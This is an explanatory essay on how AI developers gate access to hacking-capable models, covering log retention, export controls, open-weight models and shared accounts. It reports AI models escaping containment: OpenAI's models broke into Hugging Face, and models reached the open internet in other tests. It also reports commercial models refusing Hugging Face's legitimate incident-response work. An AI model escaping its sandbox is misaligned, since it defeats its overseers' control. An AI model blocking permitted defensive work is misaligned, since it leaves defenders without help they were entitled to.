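A ban on resale is harder to enforce once the customer has the exploit. A testing firm with Red Team Access could pass on exploits that Claude wrote, as Hacking Team passed on the ones it bought, and its requests might look just like an honest firm's. The developer would then depend on its contract and on asking good questions at the start, as Netragard did.

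### What the logs cost clients

If Pike & Dunne used Claude on the Tarn job, Anthropic's records could include the file server's flaw and the administrator password that the testers found in a script. Fortra avoids holding such records, which a thief could use as a list of weak networks.

Anthropic allows exemptions from data retention only for internal work, so a testing firm apparently can't use one for its clients' jobs. On privacy grounds, testing firms have the stronger case for an exemption, because they would be handing over their clients' secrets, while a company testing its own network risks only its own. The restriction makes more sense as a precaution against misuse, since a firm that regularly attacks other people's systems can more easily pass off a crime as a job.

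For exploit writing and attacks on live systems, the logs are probably worth keeping despite their drawbacks. Without them, the developer can't notice that an approved customer has started attacking hospitals, and hosted access loses much of its advantage over selling copies. But the developer could delete ordinary records quickly and allow only staff investigating a warning to read them. Testers could replace passwords and company names before sending anything to the model, but they would still have to let the developer see the target so it can check whether the test is authorised.

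Tarn's written authorisation should also state that another company will keep a record of the test, and Tarn, as the client, should be able to refuse.

### Whether hosted access counts as an export

Rapid7 and MDSec asked buyers where they were because of export law. That law has mostly not restricted hosted software, because the customer receives no copy. According to Mayer Brown, the cloud industry has based this view on three opinions that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014.

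The order of 12 June contradicted those opinions. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the two models, even an employee in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this was probably a misreading of the rules. Disclosing something to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export only if it releases technology or source code. Someone who sends Fable a question sees the answer but not the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model.

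The government's best reply may be that a rival can use *distillation*, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the export rules don't treat showing a foreigner the machine-readable form of a program as a release, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code, so it would be odd to treat a chat with Fable more strictly.

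Commerce also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners everywhere. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued. It dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court did not decide it. The Commerce Secretary withdrew the controls after reassessing "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording leaves room for another order if the risks change.

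The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology, according to Harvard Law Review, a theory that might suit hacking models better. American rules already control some technical information for developing intrusion software. If Claude explained to a private tester in China how to build a command-and-control framework, the explanation might need a licence even though access to Claude did not. The theory is untested, and a developer would struggle to apply it to millions of answers a day.

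Sending someone the weights is different, because the recipient then has the model. This is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review, but an export doesn't always need a licence. In January 2025, BIS created a licence requirement for the weights of some advanced closed models, but exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Sources differ on whether it rescinded the rule (Harvard Law Review) or chose not to enforce it (Mayer Brown), a difference that would matter to a cautious exporter.

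In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer powers over remote access, but the Senate had not voted on it by 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule BIS issued in November on data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. The rule requires a licence for the advanced chips in the data centre, so it concerns renting computers more than asking a model questions.

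China took a different approach in a draft of October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer could therefore let a customer in Milan use a restricted model hosted in Shanghai, but might need permission to install it in Milan. This is close to the older American view of hosted software. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

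### Open-weight models

If Anthropic and OpenAI refuse an attacker, he can download an open-weight model and run it on his own computers. The developer of that model keeps no log of what he asks and can't close his account. It can't recall the model either, just as Klaus could not recall the free version of ISS.

Saxe (2026) writes in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that open-weight models are "only a few months behind" closed ones, and that attackers can remove the open-weight models' safety training. He gives no measurement for hacking ability specifically. Anthropic's June forecast, which also covered closed models, implied that many other companies would match Mythos Preview between December 2026 and June 2027.

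Open-weight models also refuse less. In September 2026 Scale AI gave six models 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks, and another model judged whether each answer provided offensive help specific enough to act on. According to Oathout and colleagues, the worst performer, an open-weight model, gave such answers to 44% of the requests. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

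These figures measure how often a model gave an answer that looked usable, not whether the code would have worked, and a weaker model's exploit may fail where a stronger one's succeeds. Each request was a single message, while real attackers can spread a job over several. Scale AI sells this kind of testing, so it has some interest in worrying results. But the gap between 44% and 1% is so wide that an attacker would probably start with the open-weight model.

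Defenders have also switched to open-weight models when commercial ones blocked their work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's security team wanted an AI model to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Ondrejka (2026) reports in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that commercial models blocked the work because the team had to show them real attack commands. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers, and finished in hours a job that usually takes days. The example is very good, although Ondrejka's company sells AI software to military commands and he declares an interest in looser access rules.

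A few weeks later, OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, which covers incident response. Anthropic now aims to approve defensive users in two days. Two days is quick for a background check but far too slow for a company with an intruder in its network, so defenders need to apply before an emergency.

### Stolen and shared accounts

Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group was using Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, though not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its suppliers.

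A stolen account does less lasting damage than a cracked copy. Two hundred people can download the same cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, and each can use it for years. If 200 people share a stolen account, the developer has a better chance of noticing and can shut them all out at once. But careful thieves who send the model few requests might go unnoticed for a long time. Theft of the model's weights would be an exception, because it would put Anthropic in Fortra's position with a much more dangerous product.

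### Objections to gated access

OpenAI argues that it should give defenders a head start by giving them its best models before attackers have anything similar. The 948 Linux patches support this, because attackers with an equivalent model could have found the same flaws. How much this helps depends on how quickly people install the patches. In Cyentia's data, fixing even half of the vulnerable machines took about three months. If open-weight models are only a few months behind, many machines will still be vulnerable when those models catch up.

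Saxe thinks restriction hurts defenders more than attackers. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can test their software before they release it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, and in his view they are unlikely to rely on a closed model whose developer is watching them. He would make hacking capabilities widely available in closed models and depend on monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

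The Chinese group that used Anthropic's coding tool is a counterexample to Saxe's claim about attackers. He could fairly reply that Anthropic discovered and exposed the group, which is the kind of monitoring he wants. His argument is strongest for defensive work, where the trouble at Hugging Face supports him. It is weaker for writing exploits, because attackers may have what they wanted before anyone responds. A sensible compromise would be to give nearly everyone monitored access to defensive capabilities and to keep screening people who want exploits.

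O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, worries about open-source maintainers. Big companies can get access, but they depend on free software whose maintainers have no security budget, and attackers will eventually search that software for flaws too. AI developers have partly addressed this concern. Maintainers can apply for Anthropic's defensive tier as individuals, and in August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

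At the cost per patch of OpenAI's Linux run, $35 million in credits would pay for about 27,600 patches, though Anthropic's costs may be very different. Unpaid maintainers would still have to check each patch before accepting it, and they are mostly short of time, which computing credits don't provide.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raised the separate concern that two AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Penetration-testing vendors had less power, because a firm that MDSec turned down could try Fortra or download Metasploit. A firm that both AI companies turn down must use a weaker model, while its competitors advertise their access. Published criteria help, and Anthropic's are more detailed than any vendor's. An outside body that could hear complaints from rejected firms would help more, particularly now that the US government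 helps review the highest tier.

Approval is also weak evidence that a customer will use the model safely. Kale (2026) writes in *The waitlist is not the control* that "Vendor admission is not enterprise readiness for cyber AI". Anthropic does ask organisations to attest to their security controls, and OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions by its coding agent before they run. But the developers themselves have had trouble containing their models. Ondrejka notes that after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its tests and reported three more cases in which models had reached the open internet and interacted with outside systems. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed. An approved nine-person testing firm is unlikely to do better without help, so developers should supply the isolated test environment along with the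 model.
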